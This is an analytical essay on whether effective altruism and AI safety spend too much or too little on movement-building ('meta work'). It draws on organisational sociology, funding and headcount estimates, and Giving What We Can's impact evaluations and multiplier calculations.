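Zald and Ash expected an organisation with a specific goal to be more likely to close after success than one with a broad goal. The polio foundation had a specific goal and stayed open, but they also expected organisations with their own base of individual supporters to be more likely to survive success, and the foundation had thousands of volunteers. They thought Michels's pattern best fitted what they called a becalmed movement, whose cause still matters but which has stopped growing and whose members no longer expect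 to win soon. Enthusiasm fades, and the rewards of holding office count for more.

After the Second World War, Lipset, Trow and Coleman studied the American printers' union, an exception to Michels's law. Tolbert and Hiatt explain that the union had two lasting factions and its leaders often lost elections. Members elected leaders directly and could force a vote on an issue. They also worked odd hours, which led them to socialise with each other and talk about union politics. Officials earned only slightly more than the printers they represented, so they did not lose much income if they lost an election. Research on worker-owned cooperatives also pointed to small differences in pay. But with one union and several possible explanations, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

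Organisations can also recover. In 2000 Kim Voss and Rachel Sherman published a comparison of local unions in northern California, some of which had substantially changed their goals and tactics while others had changed little. This is better evidence than a single case, because anything the two groups shared cannot explain the difference between them. They pointed to three things: a political crisis that brought in new leaders, leaders who had been activists outside the labour movement, and pressure for change from the national union. All three brought in people or demands from outside the local organisation, which fits Merton's view that insiders seldom see the problem.

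The unions that recovered recruited more members. Their officials had been looking after existing members and neglecting non-union workers. These unions needed new members to fulfil their purpose, since a union that represents most of an industry's workers can bargain much better than one that represents a few. Low recruitment was the sign that they had drifted from that purpose. A movement's spending on growth therefore has to be judged by what the growth is for.

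Companies offer larger samples and a clearer measure of success, profit. Tolbert and Hiatt compare Michels's argument with one that Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means made in 1932 about companies whose many small shareholders cannot control the managers. If these managers neglect the owners' interests, such companies should earn less than those with a few large shareholders. Several studies found that they did earn less, but others found no difference.

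The evidence on company boards is more consistent. Tolbert and Hiatt cite studies finding that companies whose chief executive also chairs the board tend to have higher executive pay and more fraudulent financial reporting. These are correlations, and a powerful executive may get both jobs because the board was already weak. But a donor still has some reason to find out who on a meta organisation's board is independent enough to recommend closing it.

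### Spending too little on capacity

Research on charities' overhead describes the opposite fault. Overhead is spending on things such as administration, fundraising, computers and staff training rather than on a charity's programmes. In 2009 Ann Goggins Gregory and Don Howard described a "nonprofit starvation cycle", in which funders have unrealistic ideas about how little overhead a charity needs. Charities feel pressure to conform, so they spend too little on overhead or report less than they spend. The low figures then confirm what the funders believed, and the pressure gets worse.

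Low overhead can easily be a false economy. A charity that spends 10% of a $1 million budget on overhead has $900,000 left for its programmes, and one that spends 25% has $750,000. The second does more good if better staff and equipment make each dollar it spends on programmes more than 1.2 times as effective as the first's. In that case, donors who chose the charity with lower overhead would pick the wrong one.

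This research does not show that movements spend too little on recruitment, because overhead is different from meta work. A bednet charity's accounting software is overhead, while the whole budget of a group that raises money for bednets is meta work. Donors penalise charities for overhead, but they may be too generous to meta charities with impressive multipliers, as Shah feared.

The starvation cycle is a reason not to use a fixed share as a target. A limit like the 10% rule that GiveWell applies to its budget could stop an organisation from hiring people it needs. If donors refused to support any movement that spent more than, say, 20% of its money on meta work, organisations would have a reason to relabel their work. A research fellowship could call its stipends research spending and its workshops training, and move money between the two categories without changing what anyone did.

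### Applying the conditions to meta work

In these studies, three conditions make it easier for an organisation to drift towards serving its own survival: funding that continues whatever the results, staff whose careers depend on the organisation, and a goal that people have either reached or stopped expecting to reach.

The funding of meta work in AI safety partly meets the first condition, since it rarely comes from the participants. But a large funder can end a programme by declining one application, while the scattered members of a party of a million had no such power over their officials. Whether a field that relies on a few large funders is easier to correct than Michels's party, or easier to lead astray, therefore depends on whether those funders learn about poor results.

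Field-builders' careers probably depend less on one organisation than the careers of Michels's officials did. A factory worker who lost a party post went back to manual labour. A graduate who runs a fellowship can usually find other office work, so closing the fellowship is less of a disaster. Funders could make closure easier still by promising staff several months' pay if they recommend closing their own programme. Companies make a similar promise to managers who might otherwise block a takeover, although Tolbert and Hiatt note that these payments are often very costly to shareholders. Paying staff would not remove the pride in a craft that Merton described.

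The third condition is harder to apply. AI safety is still growing, so it is not becalmed in Zald and Ash's sense, and no one can announce that catastrophe is no longer possible, as scientists could announce a polio vaccine. But a meta organisation usually has a nearer goal, such as ending a shortage of junior researchers. If it reaches that goal while the danger from AI remains, its staff can truthfully say that the larger problem still needs solving. They would face much the same choice as the polio foundation, but it would be easier to miss.

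An organisation can make it easier to choose whether to close or change by deciding beforehand what would lead it to do so. The staff of a programme for junior researchers could write down that they will stop expanding if, for two years running, fewer than half of its graduates find research jobs in the field within a year. They can still change their minds, but they would have to explain why to their funders.

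## Counts of the money and people in meta work

Several people have tried to count the money or people in meta work, direct work or both, as Wildeford's test for a meta trap requires. Their totals depend heavily on which organisations and donors they include, and nobody has yet produced a reliable figure for AI safety.

### The 2015 estimates

Todd estimated meta work's share at less than 5% by comparing two 2014 figures. Donors gave about $40 million on GiveWell's recommendations that year, while meta organisations spent a couple of million. Meta spending would therefore have had to at least double to reach his preferred 10–20%, and grow about tenfold to reach an even split. On this basis, Todd called himself less enthusiastic about meta work than Wildeford.

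The commenter who had counted $4.2 million for meta work at first put direct work at $52 million. After a discussion with Todd, the commenter added Open Philanthropy's grants and set aside $2.1 million that was hard to classify, which left $3.2 million for meta work and $62 million for direct work. The share changes with each choice:

| What counts | Meta | Direct | Meta's share |
|---|---|---|---|
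| First version | $4.2m | $52m | 7.5% |
| Revised version, without the unclear cases | $3.2m | $62m | 4.9% |
| Revised version, with the unclear cases as meta | $5.3m | $62m | 7.9% |
| Revised version, if only half the direct money came from the movement | $3.2m | $31m | 9.4% |

The last row is hypothetical, but the commenter did warn that some donors to the direct charities had no connection with effective altruism. If the movement supplied less than about 46% of the $62 million, meta work already received more than 10% of the movement's money, which is within Todd's preferred range. Todd replied that some of the money for meta organisations also came from outsiders, but neither he nor the commenter knew how much.

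The spreadsheet also left out unpaid work. Volunteers ran most local groups, so counting only money understates meta work. But Todd pointed out that Giving What We Can was raising money that its members would donate years later. The organisation expected future donations to be worth ten times what members had given so far. The commenter doubted that anyone could count those future donations now, at least without discounting them heavily.

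A low share can also be a sign that meta work is succeeding. If fundraisers spend $2 million and bring in $18 million for bednets, meta work has 10% of the total. If they bring in $38 million with the same budget, its share falls to 5%. GiveWell had spent millions and was now advising a foundation with billions, so its work had greatly reduced the percentage that Todd considered too small.

Todd thought meta work seemed more popular than it was because the people keenest on it are the most likely to organise events and talk to other members, so they are the ones people meet. Suppose 50 of a movement's 1,000 members are recruiters, and 40 of them go to its conference along with 60 other members. Recruiters are then 5% of the movement but 40% of the people at the conference.

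A 2014 survey of effective altruists gave a much higher figure than the budgets did. By the commenter's classification, 20% of the donations reported went to meta organisations. That is a share of the number of donations, not of the dollars given, so $20 to a meta charity counts as much as $20,000 for bednets. Todd thought the selection effect also applied to the survey, because many people who gave through GiveWell would never fill it in. Another participant agreed that the survey mostly described the most committed members, and said that those members did favour meta work.

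Todd's explanation is convincing but incomplete, because the people who attend the conferences also start the organisations and decide what newcomers hear. A movement could spend a very small share of its money on meta work because thousands of distant donors pay for bednets, even though nearly everyone who runs it spends their time recruiting.

### Effective altruist funding since 2021

The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH) made a larger count. A group of donors to meta charities had commissioned CEARCH to find out which kinds of meta work had too little or too much money. It found that funders gave $109 million to meta work in 2021, $193 million in 2022 and $117 million in 2023. These figures exclude grants from FTX, because the bankrupt exchange's creditors were still recovering them.

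The 2023 total is 28 times the $4.2 million of 2015, but meta work's share of funding may not have risen, because money for direct work had also grown and CEARCH did not total it. The yearly rises and falls are also weak evidence of the movement's opinion of meta work, since Open Philanthropy alone provided $299 million of the $419 million over the three years.

CEARCH defined meta work broadly. Its total includes $92 million for research into priorities, which Wildeford preferred to treat as object-level work. CEARCH thought this figure was overstated because it included grantmakers' own research. About $274 million, or 65% of the total, was for longtermist causes such as AI and biosecurity. Only $53 million, about an eighth of the total, went to work that covered several causes at once, which is the closest category in the figures to Todd's second-level meta.

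*Historical EA Funding Data 2025 Update* (2025) covers direct grants as well as meta grants. A commenter calculated from its figures that meta grants fell by 21% between 2022 and 2024, compared with 9% for global health, 13% for longtermist causes and 23% for animal welfare. Meta work's share therefore shrank slightly. However, the same data at first seemed to show that effective altruist funding as a whole was declining steadily, and this conclusion no longer held once the analysis included more funders. Effective altruism has no membership list, so there is no natural limit on whose money to count, and one commenter suspected that most of the relevant money came from funders still missing from the data.

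### Money for AI safety

In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal reports that Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away over $150 million in 2025. The team has 11 staff, a third of Coefficient's AI grantmaking capacity.

Coefficient directed over $1 billion to all causes that year (Berger, *2025 Letter from the CEO*, 2026), so the team gave away about 15% of the total. Coefficient committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025 (Coefficient Giving, *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). If that figure includes all the team's grants, they make up 43% of it.

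The 43% is probably too high, because the team also works on other catastrophic risks and funds the Centre for Effective Altruism, whose conferences are not only about AI. Coefficient also does not mention AI policy in its description of the $351 million, and including policy grants would lower the percentage further.

A bigger problem is that training grants also pay for research, because fellows at programmes such as MATS do research while they learn. If two-thirds of the $150 million went on stipends, computing power and other research costs, only $50 million would be meta spending in a strict sense, and the share would fall from 43% to 14%. Nobody has published a breakdown of spending on training and research, and there may be no right way to make one, because a stipend can pay for an experiment and the fellow's education at once.

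80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* points out that direct work can also build the field. An academic who spends most of her time on research may also train dozens of students, but her whole salary would normally count as research spending.

Meta spending is growing fast in 2026, but its share of funding may be falling. Kairos has received $50 million from Coefficient for two years and grew from three staff in January to 12 by about September. Coefficient expects to commit over $1 billion this year in the areas that received $351 million last year. One of its grants is $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. That is about as much as Coefficient's capacity-building team gave in total in 2025. If that team doubled its giving to $300 million, its share of spending in these areas would still drop from 43% to 30%.

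The best guesses in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $550 million for AI safety in 2025, including about $400 million from Coefficient, the largest funder. The Bulletin does not separate meta work from direct work, and it warns that some money is counted twice. BlueDot Impact, for example, receives money from Coefficient for its courses and began making its own grants in 2026. If it passes on a dollar from Coefficient to a researcher, that dollar appears in both funders' totals, and someone sorting grants by recipient would count it once as meta and once as direct.

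### People working on AI safety

In 2017, a few dozen people worked full-time on reducing risks from advanced AI, according to 80,000 Hours. McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time people did this work in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical work and 500 worked on policy, advocacy and similar work.

McAleese's list has no category for field-building. He put MATS, Constellation (a research centre in Berkeley that also runs fellowships) and the London Initiative for Safe AI under technical research. Together they have 48 staff, or about 4% of the field. The true share of people in meta work must be higher, because BlueDot, Kairos and 80,000 Hours are not on the list.

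Readers found both overcounting and undercounting. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which McAleese credited with 25 people, thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Another reader objected that the count covered people at AI safety organisations, and so missed academics and others who did the same work under a different name. McAleese agreed with this objection. That reader expected the undercounting to be the larger error.

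The list also shows why money and staff do not match. It includes about 110 people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and about 135 at government bodies in Britain, the United States and the European Union. Philanthropists do not pay these people, so their salaries are missing from every total in the Bulletin. If the company employees cost $500,000 each, they would add $55 million to spending on direct work. The number of company employees is uncertain. Olson (2026) guessed in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column, that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which could mean two or three times the roughly 110 listed.

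In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation published estimates of how many people the AI safety field was training. They counted about 20 research fellowships, which they expected to take 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026. They also counted about seven programmes for other kinds of work, with around 300 fellows. They thought that a few thousand people worked as AI safety researchers and a few hundred did non-research work in the field. 80,000 Hours cites the estimates for fellows as evidence that people neglect field-building.

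These numbers describe what the field's meta organisations train people to do. They don't compare direct work with meta work, because a research fellowship is itself meta work. Of the seven other programmes, most train people for journalism, policy, communications or founding organisations, and only Kairos's Pathfinder is for people who run university groups. The estimates are evidence of a shortage of training for non-researchers, who are also hard to recruit, but they do not show that the field spends too little on meta work. Similarly, the few hundred non-research staff are not all doing meta work, since they include people who manage projects inside research organisations.

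The estimate of a few thousand researchers is also hard to reconcile with McAleese's figures. He found that the number of technical staff grew by 21% a year, which would take it from about 620 in September 2025 to about 700 by the following April. Most of the gap must come from different definitions of a researcher. 80,000 Hours puts the whole field at over a thousand people in 2025, yet reports that nearly 1,000 people who took part in BlueDot's courses have full-time jobs in AI safety. Either BlueDot taught almost everyone in the field, or the two counts are based on different definitions of an AI safety job.

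Still, the number of fellows is large by any of these counts. At 21% growth, a field with 620 technical staff adds about 130 posts a year, and one with 3,000 researchers adds about 630. Even 630 is less than a third of this year's 2,000 or more research fellows. Some fellows already have jobs or are still studying, and a person who completes two programmes may be counted twice. SPAR, the part-time programme that Kairos runs, expects well over 500 participants in its current round. The field may hire much faster now that its funding is growing, but unless it does, most fellows cannot be filling new research posts. That is a better reason to worry about too much training than any of the percentages.

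### Whether the balance matters for the next dollar

One of Todd's commenters thought Todd and Wildeford were asking the wrong question. A donor needs to know what her own money would do at one charity or another. The movement's overall balance is at best a rough guide to this, and people who name an ideal percentage mostly pick one that sounds reasonable.

The objection rests on the difference between average impact, which is what each dollar has achieved so far, and marginal impact, which is what the next dollar would achieve. Suppose a movement spends only 5% of its money on meta work and has raised $10 for each dollar spent that way. If its fundraisers have already approached everyone likely to give, another dollar might raise only 50 cents. A second movement might spend 40% on meta work and still raise $3 with the next dollar, because it has just found a new group of potential donors.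 Someone who compared only the percentages would fund meta work in the first movement, where the next dollar would raise less.

CEARCH adds that the donor should compare the direct work she would otherwise fund with the direct work that new donors fund. If the new donors choose charities a third as good as hers, raising $3 from them does no more good than giving $1 herself.

A second commenter replied that looking at charities one by one works well within an area but less well between areas. A donor can compare two bednet charities by their cost per net, and two student groups by what their members go on to do. To choose between a bednet charity and a student group, she also needs to know how many nets a recruit is worth, and the commenter thought the movement's current balance of people and money could help her estimate that. If a movement has many recruits and little money to employ them,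 another recruit is worth less.

The first commenter doubted that this helped much, because working out the ideal balance is no easier than estimating the value of each option. That seems right about a precise target such as 15%. But the second commenter's point holds for large imbalances, which a donor can notice without knowing the ideal. If a field trains 2,000 researchers a year and creates 600 posts for them, a donor has reason to doubt the value of training one more, even if every training programme has an excellent record.

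## What organisations' own impact evaluations show

Many meta organisations calculate how much good they do for each dollar they spend. Giving What We Can does this in unusual detail, and its estimate has fallen from more than $100 in donations per dollar in 2015 to $7 in 2025. Part of the fall reflects a real decline, and part comes from better information about what people do after they pledge.

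### From a pledge to a multiplier

To calculate a multiplier, an organisation counts the pledges or career changes it has brought about and puts a value on each. It then allows for people who drop out and for what people would have done anyway, and divides the result by its costs. A research fellowship could do the same with the jobs its alumni get.

Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, worked this out for the 10% Pledge, a promise to give at least 10% of one's income until retirement. Members who record their donations give an average of $8,491 a year. But only 59% of members record any donations in their first year, and Whitfield expected this share to fall quickly towards 28%. His formula for the share still recording *t* years after they pledge is

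28% + 31% × 0.52ᵗ.

Over 35 years, this adds up to about 10.4 years of donations per member, or $88,199. He then made four adjustments, which appear here with rounded multipliers:

| Step | Adjustment | Value of one pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded donations over 35 years | | $88,199 |
| Discount later donations | 3.5% a year | $53,445 |
| Add donations that members do not record | × 1.14 | $60,960 |
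| Count only donations to highly effective charities | × 0.77 | $47,192 |
| Count only donations that Giving What We Can caused | × 0.33 | $15,446 |

Giving What We Can gained a net 1,347 of these pledges in 2023 and 2024. Together with some shorter Trial Pledges, they were worth $21.6 million by this method, but members will not donate most of that for many years. Whitfield therefore calculated a second figure from only what members gave during those two years. Members recorded $66.7 million in donations, of which he credited Giving What We Can with $19.3 million. He averaged the two results to get $20.4 million, then added $7 million from people who gave through the organisation's website without pledging.

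Finally, he subtracted $3.9 million for what the staff might have donated if they had worked elsewhere, assuming they would have earned twice as much and given away half of it. This left $23.5 million, which he divided by costs of $3.9 million to get a multiplier of 6.

### Why the multiplier fell

In spring 2015, Giving What We Can (2015) estimated that it had already moved about $6 to effective charities for each dollar spent, and that a realistic long-term figure was closer to $60. By December, *Giving What We Can needs your help this Christmas!* (Hutchinson, 2015) gave a long-term figure of $103. A colleague explained in the discussion that the new figure included 2014, when total membership rose from 386 to 792 while total costs since 2009 rose by about 40%. The colleague expected the ratio to settle between 20:1 and 60:1 as the organisation hired more people.

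This was a good prediction for a while. Giving What We Can estimated its multiplier for 2020–2022 at 30, but Whitfield's estimate for 2023–2024 was far below the predicted range.

Giving What We Can's annual costs had risen from about $760,000 to $2 million, partly because it was separating from its parent organisation, Effective Ventures. Over the same period, new 10% Pledges fell from about 1,200 a year to 700. Its spending per new pledge therefore rose from about $630 to about $2,800, though not all of its spending goes on recruitment. Whitfield calculated that the multiplier would have been about 17 if costs had stayed the same.

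Some of the remaining fall came from having more data on members' giving. The 2020–2022 evaluation had assumed that the average member's donations stayed level, because members who kept giving gave more and made up for those who stopped. Whitfield later found that only about 30% of members were recording donations five years after pledging, which lowered his estimate of a pledge's value by about 35%.

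Members do not have to record their donations, so some who record none may still be giving. In 2015, Hutchinson's colleague thought that members who did not record donations gave at about the same rate as those who did, partly because staff knew many who kept their pledges. Whitfield surveyed members who had recorded nothing and found no meaningful sign that most of them were donating, though his sample was very small.

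Giving What We Can had also influenced its largest donors without a pledge less than it had thought. In the earlier evaluation, it had counted most of their donations, although none of them had answered its survey. This time five out of nine answered, and only one said Giving What We Can had increased the total they gave to effective charities, by about $4,000. Whitfield therefore excluded everyone without a pledge who had given $140,000 or more in a year, which removed about $20 million, or 45% of the donations from people without a pledge. He thought the multiplier of 30 had probably been somewhat too high for the same reasons.

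To its credit, the organisation published these revisions even though they made its own work look less valuable. The latest figures are slightly better. In Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation*, the multiplier of 7 is $16 million in value divided by $2.3 million in costs. The number of new 10% Pledges grew by 24% that year, although members stopped giving sooner than earlier estimates had suggested.

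### Putting a value on career changes

80,000 Hours had a harder problem, because a career change is not measured in money. Shah reported in 2016 that the organisation spent an average of £1,667 per "significant plan change". Turning that cost into a multiplier requires an estimate of how much good a plan change does. The ratio is 3 to 1 if a plan change does as much good as a £5,000 donation, but if it does only as much as a £500 donation, donors would do better to give the money to charity directly.

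As far as Shah knew, 80,000 Hours did not try to estimate how much good people would have done in their original careers. Suppose a student would have done £40,000 worth of good as a civil servant, but after some advice instead does £50,000 worth at a charity. The advice was worth £10,000, so counting the full £50,000 would overstate its value by a factor of five.

This difficulty also applies to AI safety. If a course persuades a computer security engineer to leave her job for AI safety research, its organisers need to know how much her old job was already reducing the risk.

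### Overestimates that multiply

Shah worried that calculations like these could mislead donors in four ways. One is that errors multiply along a chain of impact, so a 20% overestimate at each of five links makes the final estimate about 2.5 times the true figure.

Errors also multiply within a single organisation's calculation. Whitfield repeated his estimate with assumptions he thought a reasonable sceptic might choose. He discounted future donations by 5% a year instead of 3.5%, made no allowance for unrecorded donations, counted only 50% of donations as highly effective, and assumed that Giving What We Can had caused 26% of them. Each change alone lowers the value of a pledge by at most about 35%, but together they lower it from $15,446 to $5,824.

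He made similar changes elsewhere and assumed that the staff could have earned four times as much in other jobs. The multiplier then fell to 0.9, which would mean that donors lost money by funding Giving What We Can. Without the assumption about staff earnings, it would have been about 1.9.

Whitfield considered it very unlikely that all of his best guesses were too optimistic. This is right if the errors are independent, but staff who believe in their organisation may be too optimistic in every guess. However, several outsiders told Whitfield that he had overestimated what the staff could earn elsewhere, which would make the multiplier too low rather than too high.

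Shah pointed out that errors do not multiply if an organisation only claims an effect on the next link in the chain. Giving What We Can counts the money that reaches charities, so its multiplier does not depend on how many lives the charities save. A student group that uses Giving What We Can's figures is more exposed to multiplied errors. In 2016 the average pledge was supposedly worth $73,000, so a group with ten pledges could claim $730,000. Suppose two of the students never signed, and the other eight pledges are worth half the average. The group's claim is then 2.5 times the true value of $292,000.

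### The return on the next dollar

Shah was most worried that an organisation's marginal impact might be much lower than its average impact. Giving What We Can recruited people in several ways, and he expected it to spend additional money on the least promising one. For example, if it spent $100,000 on talks that raised $1 million and $100,000 on advertisements that raised $80,000, it would raise an average of $5.40 per dollar, but a new donation spent on more advertisements would raise only 80 cents per dollar. Shah would not have been surprised if, under Giving What We Can's own pessimistic assumptions, the next dollar given to it raised less than a dollar.

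Todd referred Shah to an article on why people should stop talking about declining returns in small organisations. Shah accepted the point immediately, writing that potential economies of scale were much greater than diminishing returns. He had considered only the effect of sharing fixed costs, such as a website, which he thought was minor. In 2021 he still thought returns were more likely to increase than to diminish, but warned against giving an organisation credit for growth that would have happened anyway.

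Giving What We Can's later record suggests that he conceded too much. The organisation spent more than twice as much a year as before and gained fewer pledges, and Whitfield attributes part of its lower multiplier to diminishing returns. An outside analysis, *My impact assessment of Giving What We Can*, found that the organisation caused fewer donations per new pledge when it had more new pledges. In 2025, however, it produced about $4 million more than its annual average for the previous two years and spent only about $0.3 million more, though some of that gain probably came from work it did in 2024.

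Estimates of the marginal multiplier differ widely. CEARCH put it at about 13 for 2025. A commenter on Whitfield's results estimated about 1. In figures from CEARCH, the marginal multiplier was only 17.6% of the average, and the commenter applied that percentage to Whitfield's multiplier of 6. The commenter added that 1 is ideal, because an organisation should keep growing until spending another dollar raises only a dollar.

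Whitfield thought the marginal multiplier was much closer to the average. The average includes fixed costs, such as running the donation website, while most extra money goes towards finding ways to gain more pledges. Giving What We Can starts a new recruitment activity only if it expects to raise at least $5 for each dollar it spends. But he had not estimated the marginal multiplier and did not plan to, because it would change quickly as funding grew.

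This is a serious omission for anyone deciding whether meta work should expand. A donor could reasonably believe either that her money will do thirteen times as much good at Giving What We Can as at a charity, or that it will do about the same amount. Even an estimate that went out of date within a year would be more useful to her than an average that includes costs her donation won't affect.

### When several organisations claim the same person

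Shah's next concern was that several organisations might take credit for one person. He imagined Alice, who hears about effective altruism from a local group, attends a workshop at the Center for Applied Rationality, starts a company because of 80,000 Hours, and takes giving pledges with two other organisations. Each of the five organisations spends $1,000 on her, and as a result she does an additional $2,000 worth of good. If all five were necessary, each can correctly report a ratio of 2:1, even though together they spent $5,000 to achieve $2,000 of good.

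Todd replied that credit can add up to more than 100%. Shah agreed, and said this was why each organisation's conclusion could be reasonable. His point was that every organisation could pass its own test while the group as a whole wasted money.

If the other four organisations will spend their $1,000 whatever happens, the fifth should spend its own, because that $1,000 will make a $2,000 difference. But a large funder who pays for all five should stop funding them, at least for people like Alice. In AI safety, a student may go through a university group, an online course and a fellowship that all depend on the same funder. That funder cannot work out what its money has achieved by adding up the impact each one claims.

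Alice's numbers are invented, but Hutchinson described a real case with a similar problem. Students in Cambridge ran an event that led about 80 people to take the pledge who would not otherwise have done so. At $73,000 each, those pledges would be worth $5.8 million. The students did most of the work on their own initiative, but Giving What We Can's central team supported their group, which would not have existed without it. The students and the central team could therefore each claim the full $5.8 million.

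Giving What We Can is open about how it assigns credit. If a donor would have given nothing without both GiveWell and Giving What We Can, Whitfield credits Giving What We Can with the whole donation, because he wants the organisation to have an incentive to work with that donor. When another organisation brings in a pledge, he splits the credit, so that organisation can claim $10,000 for the pledge and Giving What We Can claims $5,000 for keeping the member involved. Founders Pledge, which asks entrepreneurs to commit money to charity, instead treats the whole effective giving community as a single agent when judging multipliers.

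Organisations can also easily leave other people's contributions out of their costs. In 2021, Shah thought this was the clearest criticism in his original post and that it had become stronger. People trying to bring newcomers into AI safety often asked him for an hour or two, and he doubted that they counted his time as a cost. Suppose a programme spends $500,000 and also uses 500 hours of researchers' time, worth $300 an hour. The total cost is $650,000, so a claimed multiplier of 3 should be about 2.3. The time may be worth even more to the field if those researchers would otherwise have spent it on experiments.

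### What people say they would have done

The most uncertain number in these calculations is usually how much people would have given or done anyway. Organisations mostly estimate this by asking them. Shah noted that everyone in his Berkeley group who had taken the pledge would have done so as long as some kind of pledge existed, but he guessed that some of them had still credited Giving What We Can for their donations.

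In 2015, Giving What We Can asked people this question when they joined and applied the answer to about 40 years of donations. A commenter suggested asking again every year. Hutchinson replied that the organisation had once tried asking later, but members did not find their later answers more accurate. The longer people had been members, the stranger they found it to imagine never having joined.

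Whitfield's main survey asked about donations in 2023, so many members had to imagine what they would have given that year without Giving What We Can. The two surveys he ran for the evaluation implied that the organisation had caused about 40% and 38% of ordinary members' donations, while older surveys implied 26%. For the largest donors with a pledge, the figure was only 14%. He assumed that the organisation had half as much influence on people who did not reply, and admitted that he had no strong reason for choosing half.

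The multiplier is sensitive to these answers. If Giving What We Can had half as much influence as Whitfield estimated, the multiplier would fall from 6 to 2.5. It would fall by more than half because the same amount would still be subtracted for donations that the staff could have made in other jobs. If he overestimated the organisation's influence by a factor of three, the multiplier would be 1.3. Giving What We Can would therefore have done less good than it cost only if people had exaggerated its influence a great deal, but much smaller exaggerations would change how it compares with other meta charities.

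Asking people can also understate an organisation's effect. 80,000 Hours counted a new pledge only if the person said they probably would not have taken it without 80,000 Hours. In an example from someone at the organisation, Amy, Bob and Carla start with a 10%, 80% and 90% chance of pledging. A workshop by 80,000 Hours raises each person's chance by ten percentage points, and Carla pledges. A talk by Giving What We Can then raises Amy's and Bob's chances by another ten points, and Bob pledges.

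The two events added 50 percentage points, or half a pledge on average. But Carla says, correctly, that the talk would have persuaded her anyway, so 80,000 Hours gets no credit for her. Bob was already 90% likely to pledge before the talk, so Giving What We Can gets credit for a tenth of his donations. Together, the two organisations get credit for only a fifth of the effect they had.

Shah replied that this happened because the example used such small effects. Suppose a student group has brought someone to a 30% chance of pledging, and she then attends a workshop and pledges on the spot. 80,000 Hours would count the whole pledge, and the group would probably count a large part of it too. Shah thought people really answered such questions this way, but said he could not tell without seeing the data.

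### Outside checks

Outsiders who have examined Giving What We Can's figures have not found them inflated. CEARCH considered the organisation's methods generally reasonable and in some respects fairly conservative. However, it criticised the surveys because too few people answered them and some questions could encourage people to agree or to choose an answer because of its position in the list. CEARCH had turned down an offer to have Giving What We Can evaluate it in return, to avoid a conflict of interest.

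*Giving multiplier of Giving What We Can* separately reanalyses the donations for 2023–2024 and estimates multipliers between 8.3 and 9.2. Whitfield's own figures give 6.3 if pledges count only by their expected lifetime donations, as in the reanalysis. Both outside estimates are good checks on Giving What We Can's arithmetic and modelling, but they rely heavily on its own records and surveys, so they are weaker checks on whether members would have given the money anyway.

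Four people outside the research team commented on a draft of Whitfield's report, including a member of Giving What We Can's British board and an employee of Open Philanthropy. The previous November, Open Philanthropy (2024) had recommended a $2.2 million grant to Giving What We Can, more than the organisation spent in all of 2024. A large funder has good reason to want accurate figures, but it may also hope they show that its grant was a good decision.

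Readers of CEARCH's evaluation asked when the money would arrive, since some people who worry about AI care only about donations made in the next few years. By Whitfield's formula, members make about a fifth of their recorded donations in the first five years. If only those years matter, a pledge is worth about $4,700 instead of $15,446. That is only about $1,900 more than the $2,800 Giving What We Can spent for each new pledge.

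### What organisations change afterwards

Whitfield and his colleagues spent four months on their evaluation, an effort that is worthwhile only if the results affect decisions. The evaluation for 2020–2022 showed that most of Giving What We Can's impact came from pledges, and according to its 2025 strategy, the organisation made pledges its main focus for this reason.

A year after that change of focus, Giving What We Can announced further closures in *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* (2025). It stopped supporting local groups and translating its website, and looked for other organisations to take over its donor lottery and a school programme called Charity Elections. The number of new 10% Pledges had already risen from about 600 in 2023 to 900 in 2024, and it rose again in 2025. The growth is what one would expect if focusing on pledges was the right decision, though effective altruism as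 a whole may also have been growing faster again.

The evaluation led to these closures only indirectly. Giving What We Can said it needed to focus and that some of the projects might still be valuable. It gave evidence of poor results in only a few cases. Local groups had not brought in many new members, and the translations had achieved little despite a lot of work. For Charity Elections, it reported that students cast about 15,000 votes at 45 school events, but not whether any of those students later gave to charity. Even a successful programme for teenagers would look weak beside one that recruits adults with salaries, because few teenagers will be able to donate much for several years.

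Giving What We Can also dropped a plan to assess advisers who help donors choose between fundraising organisations, because its research team had only about one full-time employee. In 2016, Shah had suggested a similar, independent evaluator of meta charities that could compare individual activities and sort out overlapping claims. He was unsure whether it was worth creating when meta charities received so little money.

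Giving What We Can kept the Trial Pledge, which people can take before committing to the full 10% Pledge, although Whitfield's figures seemed to support closing it. The 10% Pledge accounted for 96% of the value from new pledges, and a commenter asked whether the Trial Pledge should continue. Whitfield replied that about 10% of people who took it had gone on to the full pledge. The next evaluation more than doubled the estimated value of a Trial Pledge, to $5,000, because people who had started with one kept giving for much longer than the average member.

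## Surveys of what drew people in, and the search for comparison groups

Coefficient Giving has run the largest surveys of what leads people into work on AI safety and similar problems. In 2023, 60% of its respondents said that one of the four biggest influences on their careers was a programme its capacity-building team was funding. But it surveyed people who had already entered the field or seemed likely to, so it missed those who went through the same programmes and then did something else. A few organisations have compared people who took part in a programme with similar people who did not, and their results are much weaker.

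### The 2020 survey

Eli Rose and Claire Zabel ran the earlier survey when Coefficient was still called Open Philanthropy. The survey took most people two or three hours, and respondents received $200. Of the 242 people they invited, 217 replied, an unusually high rate.

Open Philanthropy wanted a sample of people whose careers looked especially valuable, not a random one, so it asked advisers in areas such as AI safety and biosecurity for suggestions. As a guide, advisers were to suggest someone only if they would have given up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep that person in the field. Some of the advisers worked at organisations that the respondents later rated.

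Respondents listed anything since their early teens that had increased the good they expected to do, compared with peers of similar ability and background, and then chose the four most important. Of the 867 answers, 45–50% were clearly connected to effective altruism or closely related ideas. The rest included answers such as a supportive family or an open mind. Because people could name anything, this is fairly good evidence that the movement played some part in their careers, though they knew who was asking and why.

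The survey then listed 34 organisations, writings and discussion groups and asked how much each had helped or hindered. Open Philanthropy itself came first or second when people chose from the list, but thirteenth or fifteenth when they had to name influences unprompted. Rose advised readers to mostly ignore its high rank, because respondents may have been crediting it for programmes it funded and because Open Philanthropy could see who had written each answer.

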